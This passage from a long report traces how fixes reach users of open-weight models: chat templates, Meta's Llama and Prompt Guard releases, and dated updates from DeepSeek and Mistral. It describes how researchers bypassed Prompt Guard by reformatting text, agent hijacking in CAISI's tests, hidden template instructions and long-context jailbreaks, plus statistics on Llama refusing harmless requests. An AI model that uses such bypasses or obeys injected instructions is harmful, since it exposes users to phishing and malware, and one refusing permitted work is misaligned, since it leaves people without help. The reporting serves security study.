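Outsiders make repairs quickly. Unsloth published working copies of Phi-4 soon after its release, and the person who found Kimi K2's faults did not work for Moonshot. Some outside fixes also go into the official repository. *Errors in chat template compared to spec* reported that the template for OpenAI's gpt-oss differed from the format OpenAI had published, mostly around tool calls. In *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*, an outside contributor, Carrigan, removed 133 lines from the template and added 67, and the result became a new revision of the official repository. Unsloth's *gpt oss how to run and fine tune* says that some of Unsloth's fixes went into OpenAI's files as well.

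However, the other versions remain in circulation. In *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?*, a user compared the two sizes of gpt-oss and found that Unsloth's copies formatted the same conversation differently from each other, while OpenAI's matched. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* then offered another version, based on Unsloth's, with extra protection against crashes.

Alibaba's Qwen models have even more template variants. One Hugging Face account offers version 22.3 of *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, while sanjxz (2026) still offers version 20. Another template, *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, fixes a crash that occurs when a system message arrives in the middle of a conversation. It also adds increasingly strong warnings to the prompt after two or more failed tool calls. Alibaba never put this behaviour in its template, but someone who wanted only the crash fixed would get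 it too.

Outsiders also disagree about what is correct. During a chain of tool calls, Gemma 4's template puts the model's earlier reasoning back into the prompt. In *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, ManniX-ITA suspected that this made the model repeat itself, and tested the idea on a derivative with some of its parts removed. With the original template, 9 of 24 runs looped or ran on without stopping, compared with 7 with the correction Google was then preparing and none when ManniX-ITA removed the earlier reasoning altogether.

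Yet *fix: chat_template, keep tool-call reasoning across later user turns* proposes that Google do nearly the opposite and have the template keep the reasoning for longer, because dropping it when the user sends another message makes the software recompute about 27% of the prompt it had already processed. ManniX-ITA's result is striking, but it comes from one altered model. The claim that removing the reasoning does not reduce quality is based on single-turn coding scores, which the change could not have affected.

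Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, ran into the same difficulty over a single line break. Gemma 4's template adds one after the reasoning, but the model doesn't produce one there when it runs in llama.cpp. The mismatch also forces the software to recompute text. Gerganov suggested deleting the line break from the template. In the discussion on Hugging Face, Martins replied that he had tried this and that scores on tool-calling benchmarks fell by 7% or more. Gerganov then acknowledged that the fault might be in llama.cpp. Another participant pointed out that Google's latest tokenizer settings were inconsistent with its template about the line break.

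It is reasonable to accept an outsider's fix for a crash, since anyone can check that the crash is gone, but to follow the developer on the format itself. The right format depends on how the developer trained the model, which outsiders can only guess. When a user asked which Gemma 4 template was better, a volunteer with a competing version leaned towards Google's because Google had designed the model.

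Users can also test the template themselves. ManniX-ITA published a one-minute check that plants a nonsense phrase in the model's earlier reasoning and looks for it in the next prompt. This shows what the template does, but not whether the model works better. Moonshot's test suite measures the model's answers, but a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. A host could run it, but a laptop owner has to rely on someone else's results.

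### Corrections that arrive unannounced

People who follow the main branch automatically get every change, including good corrections. The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* reports that after Google's July update, the 31-billion-parameter model scored 62.7% on a test of telecoms customer service, up 10.1 points, and 25.8% on a test of command-line work, up 4.5 points. Google seems to have changed only the template, settings and documentation in the repositories that month, so the scores probably rose without any change to the weights.

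Some users objected that Google had not called the result Gemma 4.1. They had a point, because an unchanged name makes test results hard to compare, as it did with Phi-3 Mini. Also, if a company wrote its prompts to work around the old faults, those workarounds could now do harm. Hugging Face's new_version field puts a banner on an old model's page, but it doesn't help when the old and new files share a page.

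There is also a security risk. Elliott treats the template as a way to attack the user because it runs on every prompt. A malicious template could add instructions that the user never sees, and a scan of the weights would not find them. Custom Python code is even more dangerous. The launch command in vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* includes an option that lets code from the repository run on the host's machine. A host that uses this option without pinning a revision will run whatever code the repository contains at the time.

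Pinning prevents these surprises but also means missing the corrections. The best compromise is probably to pin a revision, check the repository regularly and read the changed lines before moving the pin. Reading the changes is practical for a template but not for weights, because comparing two weight files shows only that billions of numbers are different.

### What the weights still contain

Correcting a model's template changes which of the behaviours already in its weights a user sees. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight open models with and without their templates. With the templates, the models more often added disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and less often used phrases such as "I feel".

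If Llama 3.1 8B explains how to make a poison only when a faulty template garbles the prompt's format, a corrected template will stop most users from seeing the explanation. But the model can still produce it, and anyone who runs the weights can skip the template by typing the whole prompt by hand, as Unsloth's staff did with Mistral Small 3.2.

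## Meta's Llama releases as a channel for safety fixes

If Llama 3.1 8B explains how to make a poison even with the correct template, fixing the flaw requires new weights. Meta promised in the model card to release future versions as it improved safety, and three releases followed: Llama 3.2 in September 2024, Llama 3.3 in December 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Users of Llama 3.1 could check each release for a fix.

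Most of the safety work Meta lists for these releases doesn't fix faults in earlier models. Some of it covers new abilities, such as reading images, and some is general work that Meta doesn't link to any fault in the previous version. The table lists a fault only where Meta said what an earlier model did wrong.

| Release | Fault named in an earlier model | New companion models | Other safety work |
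|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Llama 2 refused too many harmless requests | Llama Guard 2 | Testing by people trying to provoke bad answers |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | None | Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard | Seven more languages, longer inputs, politer refusals |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | None | Llama Guard 3 for images, and a small text version | Testing of image input |
| Llama 3.3, December 2024 | None | None | Much the same as for 3.1 |
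| Llama 4, April 2025 | Llama 3.3 refused too many questions on debated topics | Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2 | Less moralising language |

### Repairs to the language models

Both faults that Meta named involved too much caution. In its Llama 3 model card, Meta acknowledges developers' complaints about needless refusals and says the new model is significantly less likely than Llama 2 to refuse by mistake, but gives no rate.

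In the Llama 4 announcement, Meta reported that Llama 3.3 refused 7% of questions on debated political and social topics, while Llama 4 refused less than 2%. Meta also reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. In the Llama 4 model card, Meta recommends using a system prompt to reduce needless refusals and preachy wording, so someone who installs the new weights without one may get only part of the improvement.

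Llama 3.1 came with much more safety work, but Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) doesn't identify any flaws in Llama 3. It describes repeated rounds of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and explains that Meta used the results to improve its fine-tuning data and tests. Meta may well have blocked some jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3 this way. Someone still running Llama 3 could not tell, because the safety charts in the Llama 3.1 paper compare the new models with competitors' systems and not with the models they replaced.

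Those charts use two measures. The violation rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers when it should refuse. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, usually measured on requests that sound dangerous. The two only make sense together, because a model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero but would be useless.

Reducing violations can increase false refusals, as the paper's figures for the companion classifier Llama Guard 3 show. Across Meta's tests, the classifier cut violations by 65% on average. When it screened both requests and answers in English, it cut violations by 86% but increased false refusals by 102%. At those rates, a model that answered 10 of 100 harmful requests and refused 5 of 100 harmless ones would, with the filter, answer one or two of the harmful requests and refuse about ten of the harmless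 ones. A host running a children's homework service would probably accept the extra refusals, but a host serving toxicologists might not.

Other safety work in Llama 3.1 dealt with risks that came with its new features. Llama 3 could read about 8,000 tokens at once, while Llama 3.1 can read 128,000. The longer limit gives an attacker room to fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Meta trained the model to behave safely after reading such examples and reported that this neutralised the attack with little effect on false refusals. Meta also found that safety training in English did not carry over well to other languages, so it collected safety data for each language it added. This safety work gave users with short English prompts little reason to leave Llama 3.

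The companion models have a clearer record of improvement. On Meta's English test, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless answers, down from 8.1% for Llama Guard 2. Llama 3.2 added a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which Meta compressed to about 440 megabytes. It suited laptops without room for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Who had a newer Llama to move to

A new version only helps people who can run it. The cloud host's customers, who rent the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, were best placed to benefit. Llama 3.3 has the same size and architecture, so the host could swap it in on the same machines. The host also had a commercial reason to switch, because the new model scored 77.0 on competition mathematics, up from 68.0, and 92.1 on a test of following instructions, up from 87.5. If Meta also removed a jailbreak, those customers got the fix as part of the upgrade,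 without anyone having to argue for it.

Llama 3.3 did not help the laptop's owner, because it came only in the 70-billion-parameter size. Llama 3.2 included text models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which are less capable than the 8-billion one, and an 11-billion model that reads images. Meta built the 11-billion model by attaching image-reading parts to Llama 3.1 8B. It deliberately left the language weights unchanged so that developers could swap in the new model without any change in how it handled text. Any flaw in the text answers would therefore remain too. Someone who moved from Llama 3.1 8B to the 11-billion model to get rid of the poison recipe would still get it when the prompt contained no image.

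Llama 4 was too large to run on most laptops. Its smaller model, Scout, has 109 billion parameters, which take up about 55 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Scout uses only 17 billion of them for any one token, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs.

Companies in the European Union also faced a legal obstacle, because Meta's usage policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence to its multimodal models from people and companies based there. Both Llama 4 models are multimodal, meaning they read images as well as text, so Llama 3.3 was the last general-purpose Llama that these companies could run themselves.

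Meta never gave users of Llama 3.1 8B a repaired model of the same size. The reason may have been as much commercial as technical, since Meta chose the sizes in each release to suit new uses. A promise of "future versions" is more useful if the developer also commits to which sizes it will keep updating.

### The 2024 attack on Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard is the best example for tracing a fix from report to release, because outsiders described a specific fault and Meta later described a change that addresses it. Meta released this small classifier with Llama 3.1 to screen text before it reaches a language model. It labeled text as a jailbreak, an injection or benign. An injection is text from an outside source, such as a web page, that contains instructions the model shouldn't follow.

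On 29 July 2024, six days after the release, the security company Robust Intelligence published *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024). Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the company, had found that simple reformatting made malicious text look harmless to Prompt Guard. SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* reports that Robust Intelligence tested the model on 450 malicious prompts, 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks. Prompt Guard caught all 450 in their original form but only one after reformatting, so the attack worked 99.8% of the time.

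The researchers found the weakness by comparing Prompt Guard with mDeBERTa, the Microsoft model from which Meta had trained it. Both were public, so they could measure how much Meta's training had changed the model's numbers for each token. Some had changed a lot and others hardly at all, and the attack used the tokens that had hardly changed. Outsiders could not have made this comparison if Meta had kept the classifier on its own servers. But with both models public, an attacker could have made it just as easily, and could also have tested any number of prompts without Meta noticing.

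Getting past the filter doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. ChatGPT and Claude both understood a reformatted instruction and refused it. The attack mattered most to companies that had put Prompt Guard in front of a model that was weak at refusing harmful requests.

Robust Intelligence told Meta about the fault the week before publishing and also opened a public report on GitHub, where Meta keeps its Llama code. Meta reportedly acknowledged the fault and began working on a fix, which took nine months. Meanwhile, the model's repository did not change. Copies from January and March 2025 of two Hugging Face users' public model lists, 5OUNDWAVE5's *llama* and Ruaneyr's *tst*, both give Prompt Guard's last update as 25 July 2024, so Meta could not have added a warning to the model card between the public report and March 2025. A one-sentence warning would have taken minutes to write and would have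 told new users not to rely on the classifier alone.

### What changed in Prompt Guard 2

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 alongside Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025 (Hugging Face, 2025). Prompt Guard 2 came in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their millions of parameters, not counting the vocabulary. The 86M model is the same size as the original Prompt Guard and uses the same Microsoft base model.

The model card, on Hugging Face below Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), describes two changes. Meta altered the tokenizer so that unusual formatting would no longer break familiar words into pieces the classifier had not learned to recognise. Robust Intelligence had reported a very similar fault. Meta also added material from red-teaming earlier versions of Prompt Guard to the training data, although the card does not mention Robust Intelligence.

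The other change was to the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. For each prompt, the classifier produces a score b for benign and a score m for malicious. Ordinary training on a harmless prompt keeps pushing b up and m down, even after the classifier has the right answer. With b = 2 and m = −1, the classifier already gives a 95% probability that the prompt is benign. With b = 9 and m = −6, the probability is 99.99997%, which is a better result on the training data, but the classifier may have reached it by memorising peculiarities of Meta's harmless examples, which won't help it with a new kind of harmless prompt.

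Meta therefore added a penalty based on a quantity called energy, which in its usual form is

E = −log(e^b + e^m).

The energy is about −2 in the first case and −9 in the second. The penalty applies to harmless prompts with large negative energy, so it discourages extreme confidence on the harmless examples in the classifier's training data. According to the card, the classifier then reliably gives its highest malice scores to prompts that resemble known attacks, even when the surrounding text is unfamiliar.

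The card compares the old and new versions on a private benchmark, which Meta built from data it had not used in training, and on AgentDojo, a test of agents working with untrusted data.

| Measure | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, English | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| AUC, English | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| AUC, several languages | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
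| Attacks prevented in AgentDojo at a 3% loss of usefulness | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Time to check 512 tokens on a data-centre processor | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

Recall is the share of attacks the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake. The user sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every prompt that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts, so a recall figure means little without its false-positive rate, which Meta set at 1%.

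Suppose a company receives 10,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, either version would wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 1 would catch about 21 of the attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 86M would catch 97 or 98. Fewer than one in five of the prompts flagged by the old version would be real attacks, compared with about half of those flagged by the new one.

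AUC, short for area under the curve, measures performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For the old version to have an AUC of 0.987 but a recall of only 21.2%, a little more than 1% of the harmless prompts must have scored higher than most of the attacks. To get false alarms down to 1%, the user had to raise the threshold above many of those prompts' scores, which left most of the attacks below it.

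Prompt Guard 1 caught all 450 of Robust Intelligence's unaltered prompts but only a fifth of Meta's. The 450 prompts were all malicious, so that test placed no limit on false alarms. They may also have been closer to the attacks in Meta's original training data.

The improvement was smaller on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an attacker's instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads during a task. When Meta allowed each filter to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, 32.4% of attacks got past the older filter and 18.8% got past the newer one. This reduction of about two-fifths is probably a better guide than the rise in recall to what a company would notice after switching.

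None of these figures shows whether version 2 fixed the 2024 fault. Meta credits the rise in recall, from 21.2% to 97.5%, to the new training objective, not to the tokenizer, and gives no result for the original 450 prompts after reformatting. The tokenizer change very likely stopped the attack in its original form, since Meta designed the change to counter attacks of this kind. In June 2025, *Tokenization Confusion*, from the security company SpecterOps, reported a further tokenization weakness in version 2.

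### Moving to Prompt Guard 2

On its developer site, Meta tells users of the old Prompt Guard classifier to switch to the new version. *Llama Prompt Guard 2* calls the new version "a drop-in replacement for Prompt Guard for all use cases". It works with Llama 3 and Llama 4. Size is no obstacle, because even the old version takes up only about 1.1 gigabytes, including its vocabulary.

Upgrading to Prompt Guard 2 takes more than changing the model's name in a program. The new version has two labels, benign and malicious, where the old one had three. If a company's program blocks text only when the label is "injection" or "jailbreak", and the company changes only the model's name, the program could let every attack through without an error message. The company would also have to update the label check and choose a new threshold, because scores from the two versions don't mean the same thing.

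Meta dropped the injection label because it found the category too broad to be useful. Version 2 looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. A company that had used the old label to catch any embedded instruction, including polite ones, would lose that ability. The 22M model also has a lower multilingual AUC than the old version, so someone who chose it for its speed might end up with a worse filter for prompts in Thai or Hindi.

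The new classifier also comes under a different licence, Llama 4 instead of Llama 3.1. To download it from Meta's repository, a user has to accept the licence and give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation on a form that can't be edited afterwards. For an engineer at a large company, getting permission to accept a licence may take longer than changing the code.

### Downloads of the old version

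Hugging Face's record for the original Prompt Guard, stored on 9 September 2026, shows 4,494,080 downloads. By then, version 2 had been out for more than sixteen months.

The count covers the last 30 days, according to documentation quoted in the thread *Model download statistics*. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, distinguishes it from the all-time count. The old Prompt Guard was therefore receiving about 150,000 downloads a day.

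The 150,000 figure measures requests, not people. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, by default the settings file config.json. This includes requests that check the file without downloading it, so a program with the model already on disk can add to the total by checking for a newer revision. One company with 10,000 short-lived server processes, each starting 15 times a day, could account for the whole figure.

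The count was 9,030 in the January 2025 copy of 5OUNDWAVE5's list and about 31,000 in the March copy of Ruaneyr's. By September 2026, it was about 145 times higher than shortly before the replacement came out. This rise suggests that automated systems or a popular software package began to use the old model, but the count can't show which. Either way, new requests for the flawed version continued long after Meta had published a better one.

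For comparison, a May 2026 copy of the page for Prompt Guard 2 22M showed 7,722 downloads in a month. This doesn't establish that few people had moved from the old classifier, because the months differ and the 22M model is the option for people short of computing power. The 86M version is the natural choice for someone leaving the old classifier, so a fair comparison would need its download count for the same 30 days as the old classifier's.

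Meta's advice to migrate was on its own site, so anyone who found the old model on Hugging Face could easily have missed it. The September 2026 record contains no `new_version` field, so the old page had no automatic banner pointing to the replacement. Meta still knew about the page after version 2 came out. *Fixing tutorial links* (betodepaola, 2025) shows that a member of Meta's Llama organisation on Hugging Face proposed corrected tutorial links for it on 8 May 2025, nine days after that release. The repository also changed on 12 November 2025. Adding one line to the card's settings on either occasion would have marked the model as superseded.

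### Llama after Llama 4

Meta does not appear to have released a new Llama language model since Llama 4, or to have announced that the line has ended. In August 2026, the menu on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page listed only two Llama models, Llama 4 and Llama 3, below a longer list of Muse models. The site still offered Llama for download.

Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the April 2026 release of Muse Spark as a clean break from Llama. The model was proprietary, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow. In July, Meta closed the Llama API, its hosted service for developers, which was still in public preview, according to IT之家's *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026).

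People who relied on that service had to find another host by a fixed date, but those with their own copies of the weights were unaffected.

Meta released the open Muse models later that year. Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, has 816 billion parameters and a Meta licence that limits some commercial use (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Some Muse models are open, but Meta's first release of its main model no longer has open weights.

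The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2. By then, Meta's site had a page for version 1.3, and *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reported the launch of another set of Muse models three days before the open release. A fix in Meta's newest hosted model may therefore take months to reach people who run the weights themselves, or may never reach them.

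The delay also gave Meta a chance to learn from the hosted model's users before it gave up control of the weights, much as Z.AI could with GLM-5.3. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be open. In its announcement, Meta describes the resulting safeguards as strong but includes no refusal or violation rates.

### What the end of a model line means for its users

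When a company stops developing a model line, existing copies keep working. The Llama 3.1 licence has no expiry date, so someone with Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop can go on using it for years.

People continue to find and share jailbreaks for old models, but Meta is unlikely to train a new Llama 3.1 8B in response. The model card still includes the line about future versions, so a new user could reasonably expect a fix that will probably never come. Software makers often publish an end date for security updates. A similar date for Llama would let companies plan to switch models before a serious flaw forces them to.

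Moving to Muse is a much bigger job than installing a point release. At 4 bits per weight, Muse Glimmer needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Muse Spark Open would need more than 400, and Meta's example of a home setup is a pair of Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes each. Someone running Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop might do better with a small model from another company.

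The company with the customer letters can't transfer its fine-tuning to Muse, because the fine-tuning is recorded as changes to Llama's matrices, which don't correspond to Muse's. It would have to train again on the original letters, if it kept them and still has permission to use them, and then test the assistant from the beginning. If the old model's only flaw is that it gives a poison recipe to someone who words the question cleverly, the company may decide to train out that answer itself or put a filter in front of the model.

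Meta's filters remain useful as a channel for safety fixes, even with models from other companies. Prompt Guard 2 takes plain text as input and doesn't depend on which language model receives the text afterwards. In its model card, Meta invites people to report weaknesses and says it will look to include improvements in future versions, but gives no date for the next one.

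## Date-stamped updates from DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen

DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team have replaced models with new checkpoints of the same size more often than Meta, which never released a newer Llama the same size as Llama 3.1 8B. The three developers put the date in each new checkpoint's name. DeepSeek uses the month and day, so DeepSeek-R1-0528 came out on 28 May. Mistral and Qwen use the year and month, so "2506" means June 2025. The new checkpoint usually runs on the same machine as the old one.

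### How a developer makes a date-stamped update

A date-stamped update usually changes only the post-training, which turns a pretrained checkpoint into a tuned one. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, from July 2026, has the same architecture and size as the preview version and "was only re-post-trained", according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

The developer can continue training the tuned checkpoint or go back to the pretrained one and redo the post-training. Either way, it collects examples of what users complained about, along with problems whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The developer then compares the new version with the old one on benchmarks and publishes it.

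A developer that starts again from the pretrained checkpoint also has to reteach the model to refuse dangerous requests. An update meant to improve mathematics can therefore unintentionally change how the model responds to a request for a poison recipe.

A new generation would take much longer and cost far more than an update, which also lets a developer respond quickly to competitors. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article about V4-Flash-0731, OpenAI had cut the price of one of its models by 80% the day before.

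In 2025, DeepSeek's service used the name "deepseek-reasoner" for six models in turn: R1, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and V3.2. Programs that requested that name received each new model without having to change the name in their code. Someone who downloaded R1 in January would have had to install five replacements to keep up.

### DeepSeek-R1-0528

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek put the updated weights on Hugging Face on a Wednesday morning and formally announced them later that day, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* (2025). Until the announcement, people could download the model but had no official account of what had changed. Ticong (2025), in *China’s AI Game-Changer DeepSeek Quietly Updates R1 Model; Users Report Significant Changes*, called the update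 minor but reported that users were already seeing large differences in behaviour.

DeepSeek credits the improvement to more computation and better algorithms in post-training. The model still has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Most of these figures come from DeepSeek's comparison of the two versions, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025) reproduces.

| Measure | R1, January 2025 | R1-0528 |
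|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition | 41.7% | 79.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| SWE Verified, repairs to real software | 49.2% | 57.6% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 27.8% |
| Average length of an answer to an AIME question | 12,000 tokens | 23,000 tokens |

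DeepSeek had the model answer each question 16 times and averaged the results. AIME 2025 has 30 problems across its two papers, so if DeepSeek used them all, correct answers rose from 336 to 420 out of 480.

Much of this improvement came from longer reasoning. In its model card, DeepSeek attributes the AIME result to greater "thinking depth", and the average answer nearly doubled in length. On a machine that produces 20 tokens a second, a typical AIME question would take 19 minutes instead of 10. A host that charges by the token would bill nearly twice as much for it. For someone who was already happy with R1's answers, the new version could just be slower and more expensive.

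DeepSeek also reported in a WeChat post that the model produces 45–50% fewer hallucinations (false or misleading statements) when it rewrites or summarises text, according to Verdict's *DeepSeek R1-0528 update enhances AI reasoning capabilities*. This relative figure doesn't show how common the errors were, since a 50% cut could mean a fall from 20% of summaries to 10%, or from 2% to 1%.

The hallucination claim also covers only tasks where the prompt already contains the facts. On SimpleQA, which tests facts the model has to recall from training, the new version got slightly fewer questions right. A newspaper that uses R1 to shorten its own articles would probably benefit from the update, but someone who asks it for dates and names might not.

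DeepSeek's own figures for the old version don't always agree. On Aider, a test of editing code, the new model scored 71.6. The old one scored 57.0 according to the change log but 53.3 according to the model card, so the gain is either 14.6 or 18.3 points. *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an outside measurement on an index that combines many benchmarks. R1-0528 scores 141 on this index, the January version 139, and the best model 173. The update helped most on problems that benefit from long reasoning.

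R1-0528 can also produce JSON and call functions, and DeepSeek supports system prompts for it, which it did not do for the January version. A host can now use a system prompt as a quick fix for a flaw. But a model that can call functions can send emails or run programs, so an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage.

### What the US government measured

DeepSeek's benchmark table covers knowledge, code, mathematics and tool use. None of the tests measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests or resists an attacker. Four months after the release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published such measurements. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.

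NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, the kind of attack used in AgentDojo, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading US models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login details.

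CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply directly to anyone who runs the downloaded model without an extra filter. They apply less certainly to DeepSeek's own service, where the company can screen requests and answers. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, so CAISI must have used them through hosted services, and any filters there would have improved their scores.

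The announcement is also openly political. In it, the US commerce secretary describes the work as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI and warns against relying on foreign models. That is a good reason to look for other tests before accepting the exact size of the gap between countries. The politics matter less when comparing DeepSeek versions, since CAISI had no obvious reason to favour one over another.

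NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so it was somewhat better than the January version. But R1-0528 still answered 94% of the requests in the jailbreak test, so the improvement there was at most six percentage points.

The third model, V3.1, came out in August 2025, almost three months after R1-0528, and replaced it on DeepSeek's service. NIST ranks V3.1 as DeepSeek's best performer but less secure than R1-0528. Customers who let DeepSeek choose the version therefore moved to a more capable model that was easier to attack, while those who kept a downloaded copy of R1-0528 were slightly better protected.

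The R1-0528 update apparently also increased censorship, which DeepSeek's list of improvements does not mention. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and it had already tested the January R1.

DeepSeek had already replaced V3.1 twice by the time CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. Careful outside testing takes time, so a developer that issues an update every few weeks can easily replace a model before the results are published.

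### DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus

One of those replacements, V3.1-Terminus, came out on 22 September 2025. It has a name instead of a date, but DeepSeek made it for the same purpose as its dated updates. Users had complained that V3.1 mixed Chinese and English and sometimes produced strange characters. DeepSeek (2025) promised "no more random chars" in its announcement, but in the model card it described only reducing the mixed text and the "occasional abnormal characters".

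DeepSeek published benchmark scores for the update, but no rate for either fault before or after it. The score on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information on the web, rose from 30.0 to 38.5. The score on the Chinese edition fell from 49.2 to 45.0, and the model's rating on competitive programming problems fell from 2091 to 2046. DeepSeek nevertheless describes the update on the model card as maintaining the model's original capabilities. A company that uses the model for research on Chinese websites would have had good reason to test the update before adopting it.

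An earlier change log entry does include a measurement of the fault itself. In May 2024, DeepSeek updated its hosted V2 model and reported that the share of JSON answers a program could read had risen from 78% to 85% on an internal test. Adding text-matching rules, which are ordinary code outside the weights, raised the share to 97%, a larger gain than the new version produced.

DeepSeek is unusually frank in the Terminus card about a remaining defect. Some of the model's attention weights do not follow the intended 8-bit number format. DeepSeek names the affected part, calls the fault a known issue and promises to correct it in future releases, so an engineer whose software depends on that format can look for a workaround. DeepSeek could have described a known jailbreak in much the same way, though it would have had to decide how much detail to give attackers.

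### Mistral Small 3.2

Mistral's early updates had version numbers without dates. The company released Mistral 7B v0.1 in September 2023. Version 0.2 of the tuned model followed that December and handled longer texts, and version 0.3 in May 2024 added a larger vocabulary and support for function calling. The company began using both version numbers and dates with Mistral Small. Version 3.1 has the date 2503 in its full name, and version 3.2 has 2506.

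Mistral said that 3.1 sometimes repeated itself or failed to stop, and that its function-calling template was not robust enough. Users of some quantized copies also had to correct the template for 3.2.

Mistral uses the term "infinite generation" for an answer that never ends. Such answers are annoying and expensive. The sample code on Mistral's model card, which Red Hat AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506* reproduces, lets an answer run to 131,072 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one answer of that length could keep a machine busy for almost 44 minutes.

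On Mistral's internal test, the rate of infinite generations fell from 2.11% to 1.29%. The card describes this as a reduction "by 2x", and DeepInfra's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, a page from a company that hosts the model, says the errors fell by roughly half. The actual reduction is

(2.11 − 1.29) / 2.11 = 0.389,

or about 39%. To halve the rate, Mistral would have had to bring it down to about 1.06%. For every 10,000 prompts like those in the test, the new version fails 129 times, where the old one failed 211 times and a true halving would have left about 106 failures.

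The prompts were long, repetitive and deliberately difficult, so ordinary users probably see the fault less often. Mistral does not say how many prompts it used, so it is unclear how far to trust the result. With 1,000 prompts, failures would have fallen from about 21 to 13, which could easily be chance, but with 10,000 the same percentage drop would be very unlikely to be chance.

In July 2025, about a month after Mistral Small 3.2 was released, ConicCat published a derivative trained further to reduce repetition. Featherless AI's *Mistral-Small-3.2-AntiRep-24B* (2025) lists its targets as endless answers, repeated sentences and replies that keep the same structure throughout a conversation. Mistral measured only endless answers, so its update may have left the other two kinds of repetition largely unchanged.

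The rest of the card is also a little too positive. According to the card, 3.2 should match or slightly improve on 3.1 in every other category, and DeepInfra makes the same claim about all earlier text and vision benchmarks. But in Mistral's own figures, 3.2 scored lower than 3.1 on three of five vision tests. On MMMU, which asks university-level questions about images, the score fell from 64.0% to 62.5%. The differences are small, and text-only users would gain from the update. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the score rose from 19.6% to 43.1%.

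Mistral released the weights before it offered the model as a service. On the day Willison wrote about the release, he could not find 3.2 on Mistral's interface or at any other host he checked, so he downloaded a quantized copy. Unusually, people who ran the model themselves could get a fix before the hosts' customers did.

### Qwen3's 2507 update

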